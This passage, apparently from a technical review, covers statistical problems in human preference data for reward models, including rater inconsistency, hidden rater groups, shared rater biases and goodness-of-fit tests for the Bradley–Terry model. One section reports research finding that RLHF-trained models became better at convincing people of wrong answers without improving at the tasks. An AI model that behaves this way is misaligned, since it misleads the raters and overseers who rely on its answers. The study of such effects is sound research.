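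The overall rate of inconsistency is harder to estimate. The paper's headline rate for PluriHarms is 35.7%, but this counts any difference of 15 points or more, including differences within the four pairs that people were supposed to rate differently. For PRISM, the main results give 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%), while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 out of 43,933 (54.9%). These figures suggest that individual ratings in both datasets are often unstable, but the measured rate depends heavily on how inconsistency is counted.

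### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues examined how harm ratings change when inconsistent raters are left out. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance they would expect in a random set of the same number of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

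Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. This is the gap between the two halves of the raters, although the abstract describes it as the shift in mean ratings from filtering. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

The other main result is that filtering changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws panels of five raters and takes the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only the less consistent raters changed it on 11. Some prompts are so close to the boundary between verdicts that removing half the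 raters at random would also change the result. The number of prompts that change under random removal is therefore needed as a baseline to judge how much of the effect is due to inconsistency.

A deeper problem is that the ratio compares scores for different prompts. If a theme contains three mild prompts and three severe ones, a careful rater might score them 20, 20, 20, 80, 80 and 80, with a variance of 900, while a rater who gives every prompt 80 has a variance of 0. The careful rater will tend to look both less consistent and more permissive. This could account for part of the correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the mean harm score, which the paper interprets as a sign that unstable raters are biased towards permissiveness. Repeating identical prompts would avoid the problem.

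Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The framing analysis rests on seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which prompt in each pair counted as more harmful. The same behaviour could come from a non-attitude or from a very unstable preference, so the categories are interpretations. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model. Their demographic and psychological variables explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a different kind of rater.

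A defender of current practice can reply that preference models already predict variable choices. A rater who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a margin of 1.1 represents it correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the same model does not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or harmless variation from variation that depends on wording or order.

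The second half of their objection seems stronger than the first. If raters have no preference between two greetings and answer at random, a well-fitted model gives the pair a margin near 0, which is reasonable for two equally good greetings. The random labels waste money and slow down learning, but they don't shift the scores in any particular direction. The labels do more harm when raters with no preference fall back on some feature of the display or the text, because the model learns that feature. So for pairwise data, a failed order or framing check is more serious than low agreement over time.

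### Finding hidden groups by asking twice

Suppose half the raters choose response A with probability 0.9 and the other half choose it with probability 0.3. A then wins 60% of the time overall, and the split doesn't show in the pooled labels, as in the first section's example of divided raters. If each rater gives only one label, no number of labels for this pair can distinguish this population from one in which every rater chooses A with probability 0.6.

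Asking each rater twice can distinguish the two populations. If everyone has a probability of 0.6, a rater's two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In the divided population, the first group's answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and the second group's with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, for an average of 0.70. Two different raters still agree only 52% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the gap between the two agreement rates exactly measures lasting differences between raters. The gap equals twice the variance of their individual probabilities, which here is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18.

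With about 60 raters, each answering twice, a checker has an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large (70% self-agreement rather than 52%) at the usual 5% significance level. If the two groups are closer, choosing A with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, self-agreement is 54% rather than 52%, and detecting the difference takes nearly 4,900 raters. A checker can spread the repeats over many pairs and compare the average self-agreement with the average that the preference model's probabilities imply. A higher average among the raters suggests that the model has averaged over people who want different things.

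Memory can produce the same excess. If 37.5% of raters remember their first answer and repeat it, self-agreement rises from 52% to 70% even when everyone has the same probability. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between repeats, and separate sessions where possible. Squaring the observed frequencies overestimates how often different raters agree, because it counts each label as agreeing with itself. With ten labels on the pair above, this shrinks the estimated gap from 18 points to 13 on average, so it is better to count only matches between different people.

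Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If 500 labels in a budget of 10,000 are repeats, the estimated overall rate of self-agreement has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for a single rater with 20 repeats. The repeats are therefore much more useful for checking the dataset than for deciding whether to dismiss individual raters.

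An even split is harder to interpret because it has a third possible explanation. Each rater's choice may vary randomly from day to day, half the raters may firmly prefer each response, or no rater may have a preference and the interface may have forced them to pick one. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeat ratings identify the firm division but can't separate the other two cases. Separating those requires letting raters say they have no preference. They tested this only on simulated data. With one-off forced choices, a rule for telling the three cases apart did little better than guessing, and it became reliable only with both repeat ratings and the option to abstain.

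### What pairwise labels leave out about the groups

Asking twice about a pair shows that raters differ, but it doesn't show which other responses each group prefers. Researchers sometimes hope to recover the groups from the labels. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that this is impossible in general when each rater compares only one pair, even with infinitely many raters. Their proof uses a population in which half the raters have the opposite tastes of the other half. Their choices split evenly on every pair, so the labels don't show what those tastes are or how strong they are.

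Asking raters to choose among three responses can reveal disagreements that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose half the raters prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, and each group's scores differ by 2 between short and medium answers and by another 2 between medium and long ones. Every pair splits 50–50, but when raters see all three answers, only 12% choose the medium one, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. More generally, a theorem from econometrics shows that if each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features and the features vary enough, single choices among three options determine how the weights are distributed in the population. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly shows that best-of-three choices are necessary and sufficient to identify a model in which the values people attach to different responses are correlated. Neither result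 guarantees that a neural network fitted to a finite dataset will find the right groups.

The groups matter because the response that wins most comparisons may not have the highest average value. If three quarters of raters choose A 80% of the time and one quarter choose it 1% of the time, A wins 60% of the pooled choices, so the fitted margin is about 0.4 in its favour. But the average of the raters' own margins is 0.75 × 1.39 − 0.25 × 4.60, or about −0.11, because the minority dislikes A so much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that the average reward across users can't be determined from anonymous comparisons. DPO instead follows a rule close to the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they would beat the alternatives.

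Repeated labels narrow this gap but don't close it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeats per rater, two populations can produce identical results even though their average values rank two responses in opposite orders. The problem comes from raters with extreme preferences. A person who chooses A once in a hundred times and one who chooses it once in a thousand look the same after a few repeats, but their margins differ by 2.3. Some people will doubt that averaging margins is the right way to weigh one person against another. A developer who prefers to count votes can ignore this result, but should not describe the reward as an average of what people value.

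### Models with terms for each rater

If the dataset records who gave each label, the developer can fit the differences between raters directly. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for ratings. The method keeps an existing reward model fixed and predicts rater j's score for a response as

rating = slopeⱼ × reward + offsetⱼ

The offset measures how generous the rater is, and the slope measures how far apart the rater's scores are for a given difference in reward. Most people supply too few ratings to estimate both well, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters (not the penalty from earlier sections) and V is the variance of the estimation error. If V is three times τ², the rater's own estimate gets a weight of one quarter.

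On PRISM, with 1,394 raters, one shared line predicted held-out ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the shared line's error. The reduction on PluriHarms was 9.7%. But when Raj trained three reward models from the Llama family to predict how coherent a response was, the correction made two of them worse.

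The gain on PRISM left pairwise accuracy unchanged at 68.3%. Raj proves that accuracy can't change when the slopes are positive, because a rising straight line preserves each rater's ranking of responses. Much of the gain comes from the offsets, and that part appeared even after Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. PEBS is therefore mainly evidence that people use rating scales differently, and it can't represent two people who would choose opposite responses. A model needs separate scores for different raters to represent that disagreement. Chidambaram and colleagues' method alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a language model for each type. The evidence for the extra types is better prediction of new labels from raters whose earlier labels the model has seen.

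People use rating scales differently enough to matter for any dataset built from ratings. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that each person's average score on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. It also found that people agreed more when they compared pairs, so Ghafouri and colleagues' figures, which come from ratings, may not apply to datasets of pairwise choices.

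### Testing whether two groups choose alike

Some divisions among raters are known in advance, such as country, profession or the company that recruited them. A two-sample test checks whether labels from two such groups could have come from the same set of choice probabilities. It can detect differences in interpretation that repeated questions miss. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so only a comparison between raters, or an interview, will reveal the difference.

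Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, developed a test of whether two groups have the same choice probabilities that makes almost no assumptions about how people choose. It computes a measure of the difference between the groups for each pair of items and adds these up. The expected total is zero if the groups have the same probabilities. The test needs at least two labels per pair from each group. With only one, it could not distinguish two groups that both choose at random between the two items, and so have identical probabilities, from two groups with firm but unrelated preferences, because in both cases the groups' labels would match on about half the pairs.

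Rastogi and colleagues applied their methods to several datasets and found that people's direct comparisons differed from comparisons derived from their ratings, and that preferences for sushi differed by age, gender and region. They found no significant change in the relative performance of European football teams between two seasons.

When each pair has only one label, as is usual, a checker must either pay for more labels or run a coarser test. For example, suppose one group chose the more cautious response in 58% of 800 pairs and another group did so in 50% of a comparable 800. This 8-point difference is 3.2 standard errors if the labels are independent. Labels from the same person usually are not independent, so it is safer to compute the p-value by shuffling whole raters between the groups. Even if the coarser test shows no difference, the groups may choose the cautious response equally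 often but for different prompts. A checker who assumes a Bradley–Terry model can run the finer test on single labels, but the result then depends on an assumption that later checks are meant to examine.

A developer cannot tell from a significant difference which group to follow. If the groups differ because they read the instructions differently, the remedy is better instructions. If they understood the question the same way but want different things, the developer has to either train separate models or decide whose preferences should count for more.

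### When all the raters make the same mistake

Raters can be consistent and agree with each other while all making the same error. Suppose they want correct answers but also respond to a confident tone. One response is correct but hedged, and its correctness adds 1.0 to the margin in its favor. The other is wrong but confident, and its tone adds 1.5 in its favor. The net margin for the correct response is −0.5, so raters choose it 38% of the time.

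A reward model that learns both effects predicts that 38% of raters will choose the correct response, which matches the labels. It is calibrated for every group of pairs, including those with confident or hedged responses, and data simulated from it look like the real labels. A second model that scores correctness alone predicts 73%, which is 35 points too high. The first model would pass any check against these labels and the second would fail, so a developer who corrected the second model to match them would add the bias to it. In training with τ = 0.1, the bonus of 1.5 for tone would multiply a response's odds by about three million.

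Experiments suggest that this kind of error is real. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the assertiveness of model outputs and found that it distorted how many factual errors raters perceived. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes the problem worse. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Rewarding answers that looked right was enough to produce this effect, without any instruction to deceive.

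The experiment gave people hard-to-check tasks under time pressure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to easier comparisons. But it shows that raters' errors can grow as the policy gets better at producing what they approve of. Labels that were reliable for the starting policy may be less reliable for the trained one.

### What choices can reveal about values

More data of the same kind would not solve this problem, and two sets of theoretical results explain why. The first, which is fairly encouraging, comes from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). The paper works out what can be learned about a reward from unlimited data if people choose in the way the learning method assumes. It covers tasks with a reward at each step, and raters who compare sequences of steps according to the Bradley–Terry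 formula.

If raters can compare fragments of any length, their choice frequencies determine the reward completely, except at steps that can never occur. If they compare only whole sequences, moving reward between earlier and later steps, or adding the same constant to every sequence, does not change any choice. These changes are like the constant for each prompt that cancels out of the score margin for language models, and they do not affect which response scores highest.

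If raters never make errors, their choices show only which response in each pair is better. If they pick the better response 60% of the time in one pair and 90% in another, their choices also show that the gap between the responses is larger in the second pair. That extra information depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form. Suppose two pairs have the same true gap of 1, but raters judge the second pair twice as attentively. They choose the better response 73% of the time in the first pair and 88% in the second, and the fitted model estimates the second gap as 2. Skalse and colleagues list this dependence among their limitations, noting that real people are unlikely to fit the assumptions perfectly.

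Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the form of people's errors is known. They split a person's behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The labels in the example above are consistent with raters who value a confident tone for itself, with raters who value only correctness but are swayed by tone, and even with raters who dislike confident answers and reliably choose against their own wishes.

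Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour leads to wrong ones. One simple explanation combines a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward and a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does. This pair takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human wants and biases takes longer. For any realistic account, there is also another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and systematically fails to get it.

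The argument about simplicity, which the paper presents as its main result, is less secure than the rest. Simplicity depends on the language used for the description, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some artificial languages the true account would be the shortest. They call several of their results semi-formal for this reason. Their more basic result, that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate wants from errors, does not depend on the claim about simplicity. It still allows the two to be separated with further assumptions. People must share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. A developer who wants to call the preference for confident answers an error has to add such an assumption or use evidence other than the labels.

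### Evidence from outside the labels

Tasks with known answers provide the most direct evidence. Suppose a developer collects 400 pairs of responses, each with one response that is verifiably correct and one that is not. The correct response is the more confident one in half the pairs. Raters choose the correct response 85% of the time when it is more confident (log-odds of 1.73) and 60% of the time when it is less confident (0.41). If the effects of correctness and confident tone add on the log-odds scale, half the sum gives a margin of 1.07 for correctness and half the difference gives 0.66 for tone, each with a standard error of about 0.12.

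This establishes that the bias exists and gives its size on these tasks. Showing that a bias is small enough would take more pairs. The previous section derived a tolerance of 0.07 for a score error in training with τ = 0.1, and getting an interval narrow enough to fit inside it would take more than 3,000 such pairs. A larger problem is that tone may sway raters more when an answer is hard to verify, which is also when developers most need human judgement. Results from arithmetic and short programs are therefore weak evidence about raters' bias on medical or political advice.

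Experts can relabel pairs that have no simple answer key. If they see only the pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the original label, the audit will miss errors caused by a bias that the model and the raters share. If both favour the wrong response in 8% of pairs, such an audit will find none of these cases, while a random sample of 300 pairs will contain about 24. Experts also disagree with each other and may themselves favour confident prose, so the audit should include some pairs with known answers to measure the experts' errors.

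A third option is to give ordinary raters more time, sources to consult or help from another model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they could not read. People were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two language models that could read the stories. But an assistant trained on the same labels as the policy may share its faults and make a wrong answer more convincing.

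A developer can test the effect of better conditions without an answer key by randomly assigning raters to the usual or improved conditions and showing both groups the same pairs. If raters choose confident responses less often when they have twenty minutes instead of three, haste at least partly explains the choices made in three minutes. Calling those choices mistaken still assumes that what people choose after more thought is closer to what they want. Most people would accept that assumption, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, no number of observed choices can establish it.

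## Testing the assumption of a single score per response

Raters can answer carefully and consistently and still make choices that no set of scores reproduces. A checker can look for such choices because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the score margin between responses A and C equals the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. Any two of the three choice probabilities therefore determine the third. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 2.33 to 1 in both cases. Adding margins multiplies odds, so the odds of choosing A over C should be 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.

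### A test on three responses

Imagine that raters compare each of the three pairs 100 times. A beats B 70 times and B beats C 70 times, but A beats C only 60 times. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that give each response the total number of wins it actually had, which is 130 for A, 100 for B and 70 for C. The data are symmetrical, so the scores are s, 0 and −s, and s solves

sigmoid(s) + sigmoid(2s) = 1.30

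The solution is s = 0.417, and the fitted model expects the following numbers of wins.

| Pair | Observed wins | Expected wins | Gap | Contribution to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70 | 60.3 | +9.7 | 3.9 |
| B over C | 70 | 60.3 | +9.7 | 3.9 |
| A over C | 60 | 69.7 | −9.7 | 4.5 |

Each contribution is the squared gap divided by the variance of the number of wins, 100 × p × (1 − p), where p is the fitted probability. The unrounded contributions add up to 12.4, which is Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic. The test has one degree of freedom because the three frequencies can vary independently and the model has only two free margins. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, the statistic would exceed 3.8 in 5% of samples and 12.4 in about 0.04% of them.

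The log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for A over C. Under the model, the first two should add up to the third. Their sum exceeds it by 1.29, which is the size of the misfit, with a standard error of 0.37 and a 90% interval from 0.68 to 1.90. A checker can compare this interval with a tolerance, which avoids rejecting every model once the sample is large enough.

Such patterns can arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this explanation for inconsistent preferences. For example, suppose A has a slightly better tone than B but is slightly longer, and B differs from C in the same way. Raters who overlook small differences in length compare A with B, and B with C, on tone alone. When they compare A with C, they notice that A is much longer and count this against A. Pooling raters with different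 tastes can produce the same pattern.

Makur and Singh (2024) explain in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that the Bradley–Terry model is a natural consequence of an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. This assumption often fails when some options are near-copies. For example, a response with a typo and its corrected copy might each beat an unrelated response half the time. Raters who see the two versions side by side might choose the corrected one 95% of the time, because nothing else distinguishes them. The model would then have to predict that the corrected copy also beats the unrelated response 95% of the time, which is 45 points too high.

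### Cycles and transitivity

A single score per response can fail even without a cycle in the majority's choices, though people often describe the failure as a cycle. In the worked example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. This satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time when A beats B and B beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two frequencies, here 70%. Any model that passes score differences through one fixed rising curve implies the strong condition. For example, Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, predicts that A beats C 85% of the time.

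The evidence against the strong condition is weaker than the evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. If all three true frequencies were two thirds, the condition would only just hold, and Pearson's statistic would be only 3.0, which chance could plausibly produce. The 300 labels are clearly inconsistent with the logistic curve, but a curve that flattens early might still fit them.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines language models' preferences among films, shows how to interpret a count of cycles. It computes the share of trios that form a cycle, among those whose three pairs were all compared, and checks this share against two simulated baselines that keep the same pairs and the same number of comparisons per pair. One baseline replaces the choices with fair coin tosses, and the other draws them from the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. Only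 the second baseline tests the Bradley–Terry model, because finding fewer cycles than in the first shows only that the choices aren't random. Even this test would usually fail to detect the misfit in the worked example.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong transitivity and finds significant violations (p < 0.01) for every language model and dataset it examines, which matters for developers who use language models as raters. The paper treats this result as a rejection of all random utility models, but that term usually also covers models without one fixed curve, such as a population in which each rater has a fixed ranking. Such a population can produce cycles. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A violation therefore rules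 out a single shared score but does not show that any individual rater is incoherent.

Developers who find preference cycles can use methods that don't need a score for each response. For example, Nash Learning from Human Feedback (Munos et al.) treats training as a two-player game and works directly with preference probabilities.

### Why ordinary preference data cannot be tested this way

Most preference datasets contain one pair of responses per prompt and one label per pair, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a chatbot leaderboard, where 130 language models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 each on average. A network can still estimate scores from a preference dataset, because it applies what it learns from one response to others with similar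 features. But the data are not enough to test whether a single score per response can explain the preferences.

The number of degrees of freedom shows why:

degrees of freedom = distinct pairs compared − responses + separate groups

A separate group is a set of responses linked to each other by comparisons but not to the rest. A single pair gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 degrees of freedom, as does a dataset of 100,000 prompts with one pair each. Labelling each pair 50 times would measure its probability more precisely, but no result could contradict the model, because some difference in scores fits any probability. Comparing all pairs among three responses gives one degree of freedom, and comparing all pairs among five gives six. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), raters compare all ten pairs among five candidate layouts for each of five reference layouts.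 Fitting a separate score to every candidate leaves 30 degrees of freedom.

The pairs in one person's ranking are not independent, so Pearson's test does not apply to them, even though the formula gives 28 degrees of freedom for a ranking of nine responses. Rankings are therefore not an easier source of such data, and different raters should label the different pairs.

Fifty prompts, with three responses each and ten labels per pair, would require 1,500 labels. If every prompt had the same misfit as the worked example, 9.7 points on each pair, summing Pearson's statistic over the prompts would detect it about 99% of the time, and a misfit half that size a little over 40% of the time. With only ten labels per pair, the checker should take the threshold from simulated data instead of the chi-square table.

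Even one label per pair is enough for another test if the responses have fixed roles, such as coming from three particular systems. For any scores, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two directions of a cycle the same probability:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

So among trios of labels that form a cycle, each direction should appear about half the time, even if every prompt has its own scores. With the frequencies in the worked example, the left side is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054. A quarter of the trios would form cycles, and 78% of those would run in the same direction. A little over 100 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting this. The test fails to detect the misfit when cycles favor one direction on some prompts and the opposite direction on others, because the two cancel out.

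### A test for many items

Chatbot leaderboards have many items and uneven numbers of comparisons, which makes the usual approximation to Pearson's statistic unreliable. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) presents a four-step test for this setting that works for any fixed curve F, including the logistic and the normal.

1. For each pair, put half of the comparisons in one set and half in another.
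2. Fit the scores to the first set by maximum likelihood, which gives a fitted probability F for each pair.
3. Use the second set to estimate the squared distance between the true probabilities and the fitted ones. If the first item wins Z of k comparisons, the pair contributes Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + F² − 2F × Z/k.
4. Simulate many datasets of the same size from models with random scores, compute the statistic for each one, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold.

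The formula in the third step corrects a bias in (Z/k − F)². Even for a perfect model, that square is positive on average, because the observed frequency Z/k varies around the true probability p. The formula removes this bias by replacing (Z/k)² with Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), whose average is p².

Splitting a small dataset greatly reduces the test's power. If both halves of the 300 labels in the worked example show the same frequencies, the statistic is about 0.015. By a normal approximation, the statistic would exceed about 0.05 in 5% of datasets of that size generated from a Bradley–Terry model, so the test does not reject a model that Pearson's test clearly rejects.

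Makur and Singh also work out the smallest misfit that any test could detect. They measure misfit as roughly the root mean square gap between the true probabilities and the closest ones the model allows. When each of n items is compared with every other item k times, the smallest detectable misfit is proportional to 1/√(nk). The total number of labels is about n²k/2, so for a fixed number of labels the smallest detectable misfit grows with √n, and it doubles when the labels are spread over four times as many items. To test the assumption, it is therefore better to choose few items and compare them often.

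They applied the test to data from the LMSYS leaderboard, in which people compare the answers of two chatbots. They tested groups of the chatbots that appeared most often, from the top 5 to the top 21, and repeated the test with many random splits. With few chatbots, about 10% of splits exceeded the threshold for the Bradley–Terry model, and with 21, about 60% did. They conclude that the model describes groups of about nine chatbots accurately but larger groups less well.

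All the splits reuse the same labels, so the share of splits that exceeds the threshold does not give the probability that the model is right. Makur and Singh read the 60% as an estimate of the test's power, but also as leaving a 40% chance that the data are within normal statistical variation from the model. Adding chatbots also changes the test's power, so the rise from 10% to 60% need not mean that the model fits the larger group worse.

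Position bias can also cause misfit. The test treats "X shown first against Y" and "Y shown first against X" as separate comparisons, while the model gives X the same probability of winning in both. If two chatbots are equally good and the answer shown first wins 58% of the time, the model is off by 8 points in both orders, even though one score per chatbot is enough to describe their quality. A checker can add a term for position to the model before testing the scores.

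### From chatbots to responses

If the Bradley–Terry model fails to fit comparisons between chatbots, that is little evidence that it fails for reward models, because a leaderboard averages over prompts and a reward model does not. Consider three chatbots and two equally common kinds of prompt. On coding prompts, A beats both B and C 95% of the time, and B and C are equal. On writing prompts, A and B are equal, and both beat C 95% of the time. Within each kind of prompt, a single score per chatbot fits these rates exactly. Over all prompts, A beats B 72.5% of the time, B beats C 72.5% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates imply that A should beat C only 87% of the time, so a test on a large enough leaderboard would reject the model.

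Pooling choices across prompts can also hide cycles. If people prefer chatbot A to B, B to C, and C to A on half the prompts, and have the reverse preferences on the other half, each pair splits evenly overall. Equal scores then fit the leaderboard's win rates perfectly, even though no scores fit the choices on any single prompt.

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) allow each chatbot a different score on each prompt and rank chatbots by their average scores. In the coding and writing example, A's average margin over B is 1.47. If that margin applied to every prompt, A would win 81% of the time, but it wins only 72.5% of the pooled comparisons. Frauen and colleagues avoid assuming the Bradley–Terry model by defining the ranking score as a chosen function of the preference probabilities, such as the average win rate, so the score has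 a definite meaning even when the choices contain cycles. This approach is sensible for leaderboards, but testing a reward model still requires several responses to the same prompt.

### Adding terms to the model

Other tests can use ordinary single labels, because they look for patterns that many pairs share. A link test checks whether the logistic curve suits a given set of scores. In ordinary logistic regression, a statistician adds the square of the model's own prediction, refits the model, and tests whether the new coefficient is zero. This doesn't work for pairs. Swapping two responses changes the margin from m to −m and has to reverse the log-odds, but m² stays the same. The added term must change sign as well, for example:

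log-odds = b × m + c × m × |m|

If the scores and the curve are right, b is 1 and c is 0. Suppose instead that raters choose at random on 5% of pairs. At a margin of 4, the model predicts that 98.2% of raters choose the higher-scored response, but only 95.8% do. Fitting the formula to such data gives b close to 1.0 and c close to −0.05, so the log-odds rise more slowly as margins grow. Detecting this takes on the order of 10,000 held-out pairs, even if the margins are spread evenly up to 4.

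A failed link test doesn't show that a single score is inadequate, since a different curve might fit the same scores. To test the single-score assumption, a checker can add a term that no difference of scores could produce. One such term is L₁E₂ − L₂E₁, where L is a response's length, E is the number of examples in it, and the subscripts mark the two responses. The term changes sign when the responses are swapped, as it should. A coefficient clearly different from zero shows that the effect of one response's length depends on the number of examples in the other. The test can find this pattern without any cycles in the data because it assumes that these features work the same way for all prompts. With one pair per prompt, though, a score that depended on the prompt in some arbitrary way could still explain the result.

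The econometrician Halbert White proposed a more general test in 1982. A correctly specified model fitted by maximum likelihood gives two estimates of the same matrix of information about its parameters, one from the curvature of the loss and one from the variability of its gradient. If they differ by more than chance allows, the model is misspecified. In logistic regression on the difference z between two responses' features, each pair contributes

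(y − p) × (1 − 2p) × zzᵀ

to the gap between the estimates. Here y is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability, and zzᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of z. Swapping the responses leaves this quantity unchanged, so the test needs no adjustment for pairs. If p is 0.9 and the favoured response loses, the part before zzᵀ is +0.72. If it wins, this part is −0.08. When it loses 10% of the time, as predicted, the average is zero. A positive average for pairs with large feature differences means that raters' choices on those pairs are less predictable than the model implies, as happens when raters weigh the features differently.

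The size of the network limits the use of this test. A last layer with 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct products, and a full network with eight billion parameters has about 3 × 10¹⁹. A checker can freeze the network, reduce the features to 20 combinations and refit only a final layer on separate data, which leaves 210 products. Refitting is necessary because the theory assumes that the parameters maximize the likelihood, and developers usually stop training before they do. With 210 products the standard threshold can be unreliable, so simulating one from the fitted model is safer. A model that passes may still be misspecified in ways that the 20 combinations don't capture.

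### What the score measures

Even when a single score fits people's choices, it may not be the quantity the developer has in mind. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two accounts of how people choose between short segments of behaviour in a simulated grid world. Under the usual account, people compare the total reward collected during each segment. Under the alternative, they compare regret, which measures how far each segment falls short of the best decisions. When actions have predictable results,

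regret = value of the start − (reward collected + value of the end)

where the value of a position is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from there. Consider a task that costs one point per step until the goal, and two segments that both begin five steps from it. One moves two steps closer and the other two steps further away. Both collect −2, so the reward account predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret account predicts that 98% of people choose the first.

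Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better, and that rewards learned under this account led to policies that better matched human interests. A goodness-of-fit test for a single score could not have distinguished the two accounts, because both give every segment one number and use the same logistic curve. The researchers needed a task whose true reward they knew. Their result comes from one simple domain. They also suspect that training or interface design could lead people to judge either decisions or outcomes.

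They also show that the two accounts coincide when both segments start from the same point, run to the end of the task and have predictable transitions. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. The choice between the accounts therefore matters more for reward models that score partial solutions or single turns of a conversation. A rater may prefer a reply because of where it is likely to lead. A developer who then treats the score as reward for that turn will count future benefits twice.

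### What a misspecified fit recovers

When no scores reproduce the choice probabilities, the fitted scores depend on which pairs people compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Statisticians call this a projection because it finds the point in the model closest to the true probabilities, which lie outside the model.

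The weights can matter a lot, but only if the model is wrong. If raters in the worked example had compared A and C 1,000 times instead of 100, with A again winning 60%, the fit would follow that pair more closely, and the margin between A and B would fall from 0.42 to 0.23 even though nobody's preferences had changed.

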